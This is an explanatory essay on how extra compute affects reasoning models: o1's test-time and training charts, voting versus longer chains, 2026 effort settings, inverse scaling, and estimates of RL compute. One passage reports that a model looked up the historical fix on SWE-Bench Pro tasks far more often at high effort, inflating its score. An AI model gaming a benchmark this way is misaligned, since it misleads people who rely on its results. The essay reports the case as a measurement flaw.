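The coverage calculation counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, so it assumes that something can recognise a right answer. A program can do that for code with tests or for formal proofs, but not for an AIME question during the exam. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random each time would reach 63% coverage after 1,000 attempts but score 0.1% with one answer per problem.

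Extra attempts help much less without a checker. Brown and colleagues tried three ways to choose a final answer on GSM8K and MATH. They took the most common answer, took the answer a separate scoring model rated highest, or weighted the vote by those ratings. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the largest gain in accuracy from any of the three methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

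Voting stops improving accuracy because more votes only make it clearer which answer the model gives most often. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote over a few samples may pick the right one by luck, but a vote over very many samples almost never will.

o1's charts plot pass@1. If that label is accurate, nobody checked many answers and counted the best, and ARC Prize's condition of an outside checker doesn't hold. This is the most important difference between OpenAI's chart and the brute-force charts. On the o1 chart, extra compute turned into single answers that were right, and Brown and colleagues could not get that from ordinary models by sampling more.

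o1's test-time curve does not rule out trial and error inside the chain of thought. OpenAI wrote that o1 learns to correct its mistakes and to "try a different approach when the current one isn't working". Suppose a chain contains *k* attempts of similar length, each with the same chance of success, and the model can recognise a correct solution. Its accuracy would then follow the same formula as coverage, with *k* growing in proportion to the number of tokens. Its dots could therefore lie on the same line as brute force.

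Even then, o1 would be able to tell its good attempts from its bad ones, which the scoring methods in *Large Language Monkeys* could not do. Its attempts also need not be independent. A model that has found out why one approach fails can use that in the next, while a fresh sample starts again from the prompt. OpenAI hid o1's raw chains of thought from users, so outsiders couldn't count the attempts in them or see how much each one drew on the last.

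### What o1's own scores suggest

o1's AIME scores of 74%, 83% and 93%, with 1, 64 and 1,000 answers per problem, allow a rough comparison between sampling and thinking. If every answer takes about the same compute, 64 answers cost 64 times as much as one. Because the gains start from different scores, log-odds are the fairest measure.

On the test-time chart, each tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds by about 1.4. The table lists this gain next to the gains from sampling.

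| Use of extra compute | Increase | Score | Log-odds gained per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, more thinking (AIME, Ord's readings) | 100× | 20% to 80% | 1.4 |
| o1, commonest of 64 answers (AIME) | 64× | 74% to 83% | 0.3 |
| o1, 1,000 answers ranked by a learned scorer (AIME) | 1,000× | 74% to 93% | 0.5 |
| o1-preview, commonest of 64 answers (AIME) | 64× | 44.6% to 56.7% | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o, commonest of 64 answers (AIME) | 64× | 9.3% to 13.4% | 0.2 |
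| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 100 to 10,000 answers, perfect checker (MATH) | 100× | 82.9% to 98.4% | 1.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 100 to 10,000 answers, best method without a checker (MATH) | 100× | 40.5% to 41.4% | 0.02 |

A tenfold increase in thinking improved o1's results roughly three to five times as much as a tenfold increase in the number of samples. The only sampling result in the table that comes close to the thinking curve used a perfect checker. If the S-curve through Ord's end points continued above 80%, o1 could have gone from 74% to 83% with about 2.5 times the thinking instead of 64 answers, and to 93% with about 13 times the thinking instead of 1,000 answers.

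That extrapolation may be too generous, because OpenAI measured the 74% at o1's maximal test-time compute setting. If the thinking curve flattens soon after that, longer thinking would add little, and sampling would be one of the few ways left to use more compute. This problem affects the o1-preview row less because it starts in the middle of the scale. There, voting gained about 7 points per tenfold increase in compute, compared with 30 for thinking on the chart, although OpenAI plotted a different model.

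The three o1 scores also don't form one curve, because OpenAI used a vote to choose among the 64 answers and a learned scoring function to choose among the 1,000. Some of the jump from 83% to 93% may therefore come from a better way of choosing rather than from having more answers. It is unclear how well the scoring function would have done with 64 answers, or voting with 1,000. Voting helped less on GPQA, the science test in the same post, where using 64 answers raised o1's score from 77.3% to 78.0%.

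OpenAI's post also has an example of sampling with an outside checker. The company trained a version of o1 further on programming and tested it on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students with a maximum score of 600. With 50 submissions per problem chosen at random from the model's attempts, it would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. That is a gain of about 90 points, or 15% of the maximum, for each tenfold increase in submissions. When OpenAI instead used test cases and a learned scorer to choose the 50 submissions, the model scored 213. At that rate, choosing submissions this way raised the score about as much as making four times as many random submissions.

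Three months later, OpenAI and ARC Prize presented results that combined thinking with sampling. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), OpenAI asked it to test o3 with 6 and 1,024 samples per puzzle, and the larger setting used 172 times the compute. The score rose from 75.7% to about 88%, a gain of roughly 0.4 in log-odds per tenfold increase in compute. That is in the range of o1's sampling results and well below its thinking curve. The two o3 points should not be read as an extension of the o1 test-time chart, because they reflect a different use of compute.

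### A reconstruction with o1-mini

Hugh Zhang and Celia Chen tried to reproduce the test-time chart from outside OpenAI, using 30 AIME problems and o1-mini, a smaller model released alongside o1-preview. Users couldn't set how long the model thought, so Zhang and Chen asked for longer or shorter reasoning in the prompt. This worked up to a point, and they reached reasoning chains of about 16,000 tokens.

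To use more compute than that, they sampled several answers and took the most common one. Accuracy stayed at about 70% beyond 2¹⁷ tokens (roughly 131,000, equivalent to about eight of their longest chains), even with extra votes. The largest run cost roughly $50.

Zhang and Chen said that this was not a replication. They used a different model, and a request in a prompt is unlikely to match how OpenAI varied the compute. A single run on 30 problems also has a standard error of about eight percentage points at that accuracy. Still, the flat section fits what Brown and colleagues found with Llama, and suggests that OpenAI could not have produced its whole curve by taking votes among a weaker model's answers.

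### One long chain or many short ones

A more direct test gives both methods the same number of tokens. Later researchers did this with models whose reasoning they could control, and the long chain did better in most of their results.

There are theoretical reasons to expect a difference on some problems. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) studied graph connectivity, the task of deciding whether a path of links joins two points. They showed that for certain difficult graphs, one long chain can be worth exponentially many short ones combined by voting. Intuitively, a model has to follow a path step by step, and a short chain may stop before the path ends, leaving the model close to guessing. If each short chain is right only 51% of the time, it takes thousands of votes to get a reliable answer, and the number needed grows with the inverse square of the margin over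 50% as that margin shrinks. Experiments with small models trained on the task and with large reasoning models agreed with the theory.

The pattern extends to mathematics. *L1*, a 2025 paper on training models to keep to a requested length, reports that majority voting helped, sometimes by more than 10%, but almost always less than a single longer chain with the same total number of tokens.

*Reasoning Cache* (2026) reports a similar result at much greater lengths on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad questions. Its method lets a model reason for longer by having it periodically summarise its reasoning and continue from the summary. A vote among 16 answers of 16,000 tokens each did significantly worse than one process of 256,000 tokens, the same total. The paper tested only votes of 16, so a different number of answers might narrow the gap.

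*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested voting on long tasks made of many dependent steps. It sampled Google's Gemma 3 without a chain of thought until it had used as many tokens as the version with one, then took a vote among the answers. The vote was only slightly better than a single answer and far worse than the version that reasoned. The paper contrasts this with earlier work that found voting highly competitive on mathematics and common-sense questions.

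However, extra tokens do not help merely because they are in one sequence. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compares seven methods that have a model work further on a problem, such as by criticising and revising its answer, with a plain vote that uses the same number of tokens. None of the methods beat the vote in any of four combinations of model and benchmark, and they did significantly worse in six comparisons. A single chain of thought might take 300 tokens and three rounds of self-criticism 1,600, so studies that ignored this difference had credited self-criticism with gains that a vote could provide. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the methods' disadvantage shrank to about two points, too small to distinguish from zero.

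Those methods rely on instructions to an existing model, whereas OpenAI trained o1 to use a long chain. The difference fits El-Kishky's account of what RL adds, and it would explain why revision fails in one study and longer reasoning succeeds in others. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) is harder to reconcile with that explanation. It tested 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and these versions had learned to write long chains. At comparable token budgets, as the number of samples increased, short answers produced without the thinking stage still did better than answers produced with it.

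## Does longer thinking keep raising accuracy in other models and tasks?

OpenAI drew its test-time curve for one model on one exam, over a hundredfold range of compute. Researchers have since varied thinking length in dozens of other models, on tasks from olympiad mathematics to visual puzzles. In most results from 2026, accuracy rises with more thinking and then flattens. This is the usual pattern on mathematics and science questions, where the longest thinking normally gives the best score or close to it. Results are less regular on long tasks that involve tools, and extra thinking barely improves accuracy on some visual tasks. Accuracy falls steadily with more thinking mainly on tasks that researchers designed to mislead the model.

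The shape of a curve also depends on how researchers vary the thinking. They can force a length, choose a trained effort setting, or leave the length to the model and sort its answers by length afterwards.

### Forcing a model to stop or continue

According to *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), many teams had tried to copy o1 by January 2025, four months after OpenAI's announcement, but none had openly reproduced a clear test-time curve. The researchers set out to do so as simply as possible. They started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary open model with 32 billion parameters, and collected 59,029 questions, largely in mathematics and science. Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model wrote a chain of thought and a solution for each. The researchers then kept 1,000 questions that covered many subjects and that two Qwen models had failed to solve. Training on them took 26 minutes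 on 16 graphics processors and involved no reinforcement learning.

The researchers used a method they call budget forcing to control how long the new model thought. The model writes a special marker when it finishes thinking. To shorten its thinking, a program inserts that marker at a chosen limit and adds "Final Answer:", so the model has to answer with whatever it has worked out. To lengthen its thinking, the program blocks the marker and adds "Wait" instead. In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and tries to stop. The program adds "Wait", and the model rereads the question, counts again and finds three.

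Accuracy rose with the number of thinking tokens on all three tests: AIME 2024, 500 competition problems from MATH, and the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond. Unlike OpenAI, the researchers put numbers on the compute axes. The last point on the AIME curve is at 57%, with an average of 7,320 thinking tokens. The curve flattened once the program had made the model continue six times, and forcing it to continue too often sent it into repetitive loops.

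Much of that rise comes from the part of the curve where the program cut the model short. The model solved 15 AIME problems (50.0%) when it stopped by itself and 17 (56.7%) with budget forcing. Budget forcing added two problems out of 500 on MATH and six out of 198 on GPQA. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) presents this as a general weakness of the method. It attributes the rising curve largely to the maximum length, and finds that training on long chains of thought has no significant effect on the curve's shape. Adding "Wait" can make a model switch back and forth between answers.

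A curve made by cutting chains of thought short will almost certainly rise, because a model that needs several steps to solve a problem does badly if a program stops it halfway. The curve ends at the model's usual score, the one it gets when allowed to finish. To show whether extra compute improves on that score, the curve needs points beyond the length at which the model would have stopped by itself.

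In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested the open reasoning models QwQ and LIMO and several versions of DeepSeek-R1. On 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, raising the token limit improved accuracy up to about 16,000 tokens, and further increases helped less and less. They then made the models continue for 40 more steps by adding "Wait" or "Alternatively" at the end of each attempt. QwQ and the smallest R1 version, with 1.5 billion parameters, got steadily worse. LIMO and the R1 versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters improved at first, then fluctuated.

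The models rarely found and fixed their own mistakes. They corrected a wrong answer less than 10% of the time, and the 32-billion-parameter R1 kept its original wrong answer in 72% of cases. QwQ and the smallest R1 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. These results apply to models forced to extend their reasoning. *It's Not That Simple* distinguishes them from models such as the full DeepSeek-R1, which learn to lengthen their own chains during reinforcement learning and exceed their earlier peak accuracy when they do.

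### Why long answers are often wrong

When a model chooses how long to think, it tends to write more on harder problems, which it also gets wrong more often. Its long answers can therefore be less accurate than its short ones even if thinking longer helps on every problem.

A test-time curve has to compare different amounts of thinking on the same problems. Suppose a model writes 2,000 tokens on each easy problem and gets 90% of them right, and writes 20,000 on each hard problem and gets 40% right. A chart of accuracy against length would slope downwards, as if longer thinking were harmful. But if a program cut the hard answers off at 2,000 tokens and accuracy on them fell to 5%, the extra 18,000 tokens would have raised accuracy on those problems by 35 points.

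*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research study, compared nine models on eight kinds of task, ranging from mathematics and science to scheduling meetings and finding a way through mazes. Five of the models were reasoning models, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and four were ordinary models such as GPT-4o. The researchers found that training for longer thinking helped on all eight kinds of task, but by very different amounts, and that the benefit shrank as problems got harder.

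Four of the eight benchmarks grade their problems by difficulty, and the models' accuracy held up better on some than on others as difficulty rose. In the travelling salesman problem, the model must find the shortest route through a set of points, and each level adds more points. The models wrote more as the problem grew until about level 6, after which their answers stopped getting longer and accuracy fell much faster. On the scheduling task, the models kept writing more as the constraints tightened, and their accuracy held up better.

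On GPQA, the reasoning models used more tokens on chemistry and biology questions than on others but did worse on them. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek-R1 used at least five times as many tokens as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scored within three points of it.

These findings all compare different problems or different models. They don't show how one model's score on a given problem changes with more or less thinking, so they are weak evidence about the shape of a test-time curve. The travelling salesman result is better evidence about how models divide their effort. A model that chooses how long to think may stop adding tokens just when the problems become too hard for it.

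Zeng and colleagues controlled for problem difficulty by drawing five answers to each question and sorting them by length. The longest answers were about twice as long as the shortest, a difference that would raise accuracy by about nine points on o1's curve. But the longest answers were no more accurate than the shortest on any of the four benchmarks, and they were sometimes less accurate on the AIME and a set of olympiad problems. When a model got the same question both right and wrong, its wrong answers were longer on average.

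Sorting still does not make this a test-time curve, because an answer's length depends partly on luck. The model finishes quickly if it finds a good approach early, but after a bad start it tries other approaches and often runs out of good ones. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a study of this switching in which wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones and changed approach 418% more often. The long answers may well have been going wrong before they became long, and stopping them early would not have made them right.

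Muennighoff and colleagues also tested their s1 model with rejection sampling, in which a program discards answers and draws new ones until each fits within a length limit. Accuracy on the AIME fell as they raised the limit, whereas it rose with budget forcing. Both results are valid, but only budget forcing shows how accuracy changes when the model has more or less room to think.

### Effort settings in the models of 2026

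Most users today vary how long a model thinks through an effort setting, which developers build in during training. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways of doing this. OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss to follow effort keywords in its instructions. The Chinese company Moonshot AI penalised its Kimi K3 model during training for exceeding a token budget on each problem. Thinking Machines Lab included an effort value in Inkling's reinforcement learning and penalised the model for every token it wrote. Qwen3 is closer to budget forcing, since a program interrupts its thinking when the budget runs out.

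A trained setting should give a fairer curve than a forced cut, because the model was trained to give its best answer at that length. The curve should start higher and rise less steeply. It can still be uneven, because even with this training the model may fail at a higher setting on a problem it solves at a lower one.

DeepSeek's figures for its V4.1 Flash model, which *Exstill* (2026) cites in a paper on chip design, are the closest match to the o1 chart. Raising the effort setting from 25 to 100 increased the average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many output tokens. That is 23 points per tenfold increase in compute, compared with 30 on o1's test-time chart. DeepSeek's two settings span a much narrower range than OpenAI's data, but the results suggest that the slope was not unique to o1 or to one exam.

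Sun and colleagues ran the widest independent test, with eight models from 2026 on four benchmarks. They gave each model ten attempts at every AIME 2026 problem and one attempt at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, which a model completes by typing commands into a computer. The table shows the share of problems solved by five of the models. The top setting is the highest the researchers ran, because they could not afford the most expensive setting of OpenAI's models.

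| Model | AIME, low | AIME, high | AIME, top | Terminal-Bench, low | Terminal-Bench, high | Terminal-Bench, top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 94.7% | 96.7% | 49.4% | 62.9% | 70.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.7% | 89.0% | 90.7% | 77.5% | 80.9% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96.3% | 97.3% | 95.3% | 56.2% | 64.0% | 69.7% |
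| Inkling | 77.7% | 93.7% | 94.3% | 31.5% | 36.0% | 37.1% |

On the AIME, seven of the eight models got their best score, or tied for it, at the top setting. The exception, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored two points below its best there. Most of the gain came between the low and high settings, and going from high to top added two points or less for all five models in the table. Much of this flattening occurred because scores were near the 100% maximum. The pattern was the same on GPQA, where Kimi K3 rose from 84.2% at low effort to 94.3% at the top setting and Sol rose from 91.0% to 93.1%.

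Claude Sonnet 5 scored higher with thinking switched off than at low effort, both on the AIME (79.7% versus 72.3%) and on GPQA. This may be because the model can still work through a problem in its visible answer when thinking is off, possibly at greater length than it does at low effort. "No thinking" is therefore not a reliable zero point for a compute axis.

### Long tasks with tools

In the Terminal-Bench results, three of the eight models scored highest below their top effort setting. Sol and Kimi K3 peaked at high effort, and Inkling got its best score, 42.7%, with thinking switched off. At its top setting, Sol solved five tasks it had failed at high effort, but failed eight it had solved.

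Chance could account for most of these reversals. Each model attempted each task only once, and the 95% confidence interval for a single score is usually nearly 20 points wide. When Sun and colleagues ran a similar benchmark four times, tasks went from solved to unsolved about as often as chance would produce. The results show that a user cannot count on the top setting for any particular task, but not that extra thinking harms performance on such tasks.

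A rising curve can also mislead on tasks with tools. SWE-Bench Pro tests whether models can fix problems in real software projects, and its original version left each project's history in place, including the change that had solved the problem. Sol looked up that change on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at the top setting, while its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and blocked most of the internet, Sol scored 59.1% at both settings. The sample has only 44 tasks, so the test could have missed a modest real gain, but much of the apparent benefit of thinking in the original test probably came from finding the answer more often.

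Higher effort reliably means more compute on a single exam question, but it may mean less on a task with hundreds of steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists scores for OpenAI's newest model at six effort settings on a benchmark of interactive puzzles whose rules the model must work out by acting. With ARC Prize's standard software, Astra's score rose with each step in effort, from 17.5% at low to 62.7% at the maximum. But the total bill fell from $38,166 to $26,098, probably because a model that thinks more about each move needs fewer moves. A chart of score against cost would therefore show the best score at the lowest cost.

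The same page has results from software that let Astra keep its earlier reasoning between moves and condense long histories. All six settings then scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, so the curve was nearly flat, close to the maximum score. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a similar effect with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored roughly three times as high with both features on while using fewer output tokens. How a model uses its compute from one move to the next can matter more than how much it uses on each move.

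Other results show the gentle flattening that is common on exam questions. OpenAI reports a best score of 53.6 for Sol on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, 13.1 points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. At medium effort, Sol was still 11.4 points ahead, so raising the effort further added only 1.7 points. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* draws lines between the same model's results at different reasoning levels and describes them as "typically showing asymptotic behavior", meaning that they level off towards a limit.

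### Where extra thinking adds little

On some tasks, longer thinking barely raises accuracy even when the model has plenty of room to improve. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested models on 85 visual problems, such as counting objects in an image. Raising the effort of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from none to extra high increased the cost per problem nearly a hundredfold, about the same range as o1's test-time chart. Accuracy rose from 2.4% to 10.6%, or from two problems to nine. That is about 4 points per tenfold increase, compared with o1's 30. Claude Fable 5's accuracy did not improve with 31 times the spending. Humans did far better than every model. The paper attributes the models' failure to information they fail to take from the image, which more text cannot supply.

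*CaveBench* (2026) compared low and high effort on 200 questions about physical mechanisms in images. At high effort, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 74.0% for OpenAI's Sol but fell from 15.5% to 8.0% for Google's Gemini. The effect on Sol also varied by mechanism, with accuracy rising from 40% to 100% on driven pendulums but falling from 70% to 50% on a test of stress in transparent material. Each mechanism had only ten questions, so that drop is a difference of two answers, but the comparison between the two models uses all 200 questions. The paper suggests that more effort may help a model pick up more details of an image without ensuring that it interprets them correctly.

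*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that effort also made no significant difference on two sets of questions about what other people know and believe, and that slow thinking hurt performance on more complex questions of this kind. Unlike all these tasks, mathematics problems contain everything needed to reach the answer, and the model can often check a result. A longer chain of thought helps more under those conditions than when the model has misread a picture or a situation at the start.

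### Where accuracy falls

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, states that studies consistently find an inverted U, in which accuracy rises with chain length, peaks and then declines. That claim is too strong for the effort settings of 2026, because the top setting was usually the best on the AIME and GPQA. The inverted U better describes chains that a program keeps extending, as in the work of Zeng and colleagues, or the results when researchers look inside a single chain.

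*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) takes the second approach, asking models for their answers at successive points in a chain of thought and measuring accuracy at each point. Across six models, 41.1% to 74.4% of the thinking came after accuracy had peaked, and final accuracy was 5.6 to 13.4 points below the peak. These losses may be overstated, because the highest of many noisy measurements is usually higher than the true value. Finding the peak also requires knowing the right answer, so a user would not know when to stop. Still, the paper supports the view that much of a long chain of thought does not improve the answer.

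*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest drops in accuracy with longer thinking. The researchers saw no such drops on standard arithmetic tests, so they built tasks to look for them. One prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer to all 2,500 questions of this type is 2, and models were almost always right with little or no thinking. When the researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to think for longer, its accuracy dropped from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%, and to about 80% with irrelevant computer code in the prompt.

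"Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute" varied reasoning length in two ways, by requesting a reasoning budget and by sorting five unconstrained answers to each question by length. DeepSeek-R1's sharpest fall, from 70% to 30% with five distractions in the prompt, appeared only with the second method, so it may partly reflect longer reasoning in runs that had already gone wrong. Claude Opus 4 got worse under both methods, which makes its result more convincing. OpenAI's o3, however, improved with longer thinking on the prompts that contained code.

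The chains of thought suggest why longer reasoning lowered accuracy. The models kept returning to the irrelevant material and tried to use everything in the prompt. Another set contained trivial questions that imitated famous puzzles. One gave the odds of a shared birthday in a room and then asked how many rooms there were. Models recognised the birthday paradox and began the usual calculation. o3 did better when the researchers added more distractions, apparently because these made the puzzle harder to recognise.

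In a more practical task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, but with longer thinking Claude Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Showing the model 8 or 16 other students with their grades largely corrected this, and longer thinking then did little harm.

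## What did the training chart measure, and how much compute lay behind it?

OpenAI labelled the horizontal axis of its left-hand chart "train-time compute". Literally, that covers everything from the start of pre-training to the last round of RL, but some early readers took it to mean mainly pre-training. The day after the launch, Romero (2024) wrote in *OpenAI o1*, an essay for his newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, that the growth on the training chart "represents the old pre-training paradigm". On that reading, only the test-time chart was new. Romero concluded that developers could replace the gains from feeding a model more data with gains from letting it think longer, so models would not have to grow to become smarter.

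If the axis counts only RL, the chart is not evidence for that trade, because pre-training stays constant along the curve. The confusion continued after the launch. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* links train-time compute to RL but places it in "the initial training", which most readers would take to mean pre-training.

### Why the axis almost certainly means RL

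OpenAI's announcement uses "train-time compute" as another name for more RL, which suggests that the training in the left-hand chart was RL. Dan Roberts, an OpenAI researcher, later confirmed this in a talk at an event run by the investment firm Sequoia. According to the Chinese translation in Roger's Note's *九年內實現AGI?* (2025), he first described the chart as showing something familiar to everyone who trains AI models, which may help explain why people mistook it for pre-training. Later in the talk, he said that the training in it was RL.

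Epoch AI reached the same conclusion in 2025 about OpenAI's later chart for o3. The lowest o1 point on that chart has a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, yet it scores about 25% on the AIME. If the axis counted all training compute, the model at that point would have had almost no pre-training. Epoch AI thinks such a model would do badly on an exam that leading models struggled with until late 2024. OpenAI would also have had to train many versions of o1 with very incomplete pre-training, which makes little sense.

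The same argument applies to the original o1 chart, but it is weaker because the axis covers only a hundredfold range. Ord reads the lowest dot as about 33%. GPT-4o, with its pre-training complete, solved only about 10% of the 2024 problems. A model with a hundredth of o1's total training compute could hardly have scored about three times as high as GPT-4o.

The chart leaves out the model as it was before RL, because a logarithmic axis has no zero. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025), a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, says that OpenAI made o1 by applying RL to GPT-4o. If that is right, accuracy rose by more than 20 points between GPT-4o and the first dot, using about 1% of the RL compute behind the last dot. The other 99% raised it by about 33 points. Some of the early gain may have come from other training, such as fine-tuning on written examples of good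 reasoning.

### The o3 chart

When OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, it extended the training curve with a livestream chart that plots both models' AIME accuracy against compute. The o1 points cover a thousandfold increase in compute, and the o3 points continue for another tenfold. Accuracy rises from roughly 25% at the first o1 point to roughly 88% at the last o3 point, or about 16 points per tenfold increase in compute, close to the 16.5 on the original training chart. However, the two charts use different versions of the AIME, so their points do not belong on one curve. Epoch AI notes that the presenters said nothing about the chart beyond what it shows.

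In the written announcement, OpenAI (2025) claimed that large-scale RL shows the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pre-training. This claim is modest because it gives the direction of the trend but not the rate. RL could follow the same trend and still need far more compute than pre-training for each gain.

OpenAI also wrote that it had increased both training compute and inference-time reasoning by an order of magnitude. If the o3 data points used ten times as much thinking as the o1 data points, some of the rise between them came from test-time compute. On o1's test-time curve, ten times the thinking raised the score by about 30 points, more than a tenfold increase in training compute does on the o3 chart.

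OpenAI's other comparisons suggest that thinking time does not explain all of o3's improvement over o1. On the 2025 AIME, o3 had a better trade-off between cost and accuracy, so its gains did not come only from spending more on longer answers. OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese also attributed o3's lead to the larger scale of its RL, according to The Decoder. But OpenAI also trained o3 to use tools such as web search and a Python interpreter, and may have improved its algorithms and training problems between the two models. Drawing a single line through both models attributes any gains from these changes to compute.

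### How RL uses compute

Because neither chart gives absolute amounts of compute, outsiders have to estimate them from other models. The estimates depend on how much text a model writes during RL, when it answers each problem between a few and hundreds of times, according to Patel and Kourabi. Much of the compute therefore goes on writing text, and even a small set of problems can use a lot of compute. The Chinese company Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs in one RL stage for its Qwen3 model. Patel and Kourabi describe RL as efficient in data but inefficient in compute, so OpenAI's description of o1's training as "highly data-efficient" is little help in estimating how much compute it took.

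Epoch AI's estimate for Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, shows how the total adds up. Its RL ran for 90 steps of 64 problems each, and the model wrote eight answers to each problem. If an answer averaged 10,000 tokens, the model wrote about 460 million tokens. A rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token, which gives about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations (a 4 followed by 19 zeros). The 10,000 is the least certain number, because Epoch AI took it from the middle of a graph and did not know the true average.

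This calculation also suggests that compute on a training chart may not be proportional to the number of training steps. If RL makes a model write longer answers, as it often does, later steps use more compute than earlier ones.

### Estimates from other models

Epoch AI's estimates for three reasoning models differ enormously.

| Model | RL compute, in operations | Compared with pre-training |
|---|---|---|
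| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6 × 10²³ | about 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | about 1 × 10²³ | under 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | under 10²⁰ | under 0.01% |

DeepSeek-R1 is the most useful comparison because its benchmark scores were very similar to o1's. Ege Erdil, writing for Epoch AI, estimated that R1's RL required about 2 trillion tokens and cost about $1 million. But R1 may be a poor guide to o1, because o1 is much more expensive to run and so is probably larger, and a larger model needs more compute for each token it generates in training. The two companies may also have differed in how efficiently they trained. DeepSeek had less compute and so more reason to save it, while OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023 and may have had better methods.

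Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra has 253 billion parameters. Nvidia reported that the model's RL used 140,000 H100 chip-hours. Epoch AI assumed the chips ran at 30% of their top speed, which gives about 1.5 × 10²³ operations. Before RL, Nvidia did supervised fine-tuning on chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft did the same for Phi-4-reasoning with chains of thought from OpenAI's o3-mini. Both models therefore had less left to learn during RL, whereas OpenAI had no public reasoning model to learn from when it trained o1.

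DeepSeek-R1 used roughly 15,000 times as much RL compute as Phi-4-reasoning, but Epoch AI describes Phi-4-reasoning's scores as impressive too. A good score therefore does not show how much RL compute a developer used.

A remark by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, suggests a scale similar to the R1 estimate. In a January 2025 essay, he wrote that every company was still spending little on RL, and that "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains." He added that companies were working quickly to raise this to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. Epoch AI, which quotes the passage, could not tell whether the two figures referred to particular models or were only illustrations. Amodei was also presumably guessing about other companies' models.

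If o1's RL cost the same as R1's, the first point on the original training chart would represent about $10,000 of compute and the last about $1 million. The last o3 point would represent about $10 million. These figures are only illustrative, and the real ones could be many times higher. Epoch AI concluded that o1, and most likely o3, used less compute for RL than the largest training runs of the time used in total, which was over 10²⁶ operations. It thought the gap was probably not many orders of magnitude.

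These figures cover only the final training run. A developer may also run many experiments to find suitable problems and scoring methods, and Epoch AI does not know whether OpenAI counts any of that compute on its axis.

### Why the starting size matters

The cost of moving one step along the training chart depends on how RL compares with pre-training at the start. Let *r* be RL compute divided by pre-training compute. If a developer uses ten times as much RL and leaves pre-training alone, total training compute is multiplied by

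(1 + 10*r*)/(1 + *r*)

The table sets pre-training compute at 100 and shows the total before and after the increase.

| RL compute at the start | Total before | Total after ten times the RL | Total multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 110 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 110 | 200 | 1.8 |
| 20 (the estimate for DeepSeek-R1) | 120 | 300 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 200 | 1,100 | 5.5 |

If the training curve stays straight, each tenfold increase in RL compute adds about 16 points on the AIME. When RL uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, that increase raises total compute by about 9%. When the two use equal compute, it multiplies the total by 5.5. The chart would look the same in both cases.

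A curve with strongly diminishing returns could still excite people inside the companies because, for a while, they could move along it much faster than they could increase total training compute.

Roberts presented the increase in RL as OpenAI's plan. His diagram showed no RL compute in GPT-4o, some in o1 and perhaps a little more in o3, followed by later models in which RL compute would be large and eventually dominant. The diagram reversed a well-known slide by the AI researcher Yann LeCun in which pre-training is the cake and RL the cherry on top. According to Roger's Note, Roberts wanted a cherry big enough to crush the cake. He called the diagram schematic but said it pointed in the right direction.

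### Epoch AI's crossover forecast

In 2025, Epoch AI forecast how long RL compute could keep growing faster than total training compute. OpenAI had released o3 four months after o1, with ten times the compute on the training axis. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would reach the scale of the largest training runs "perhaps within a year". After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was rising about fourfold a year.

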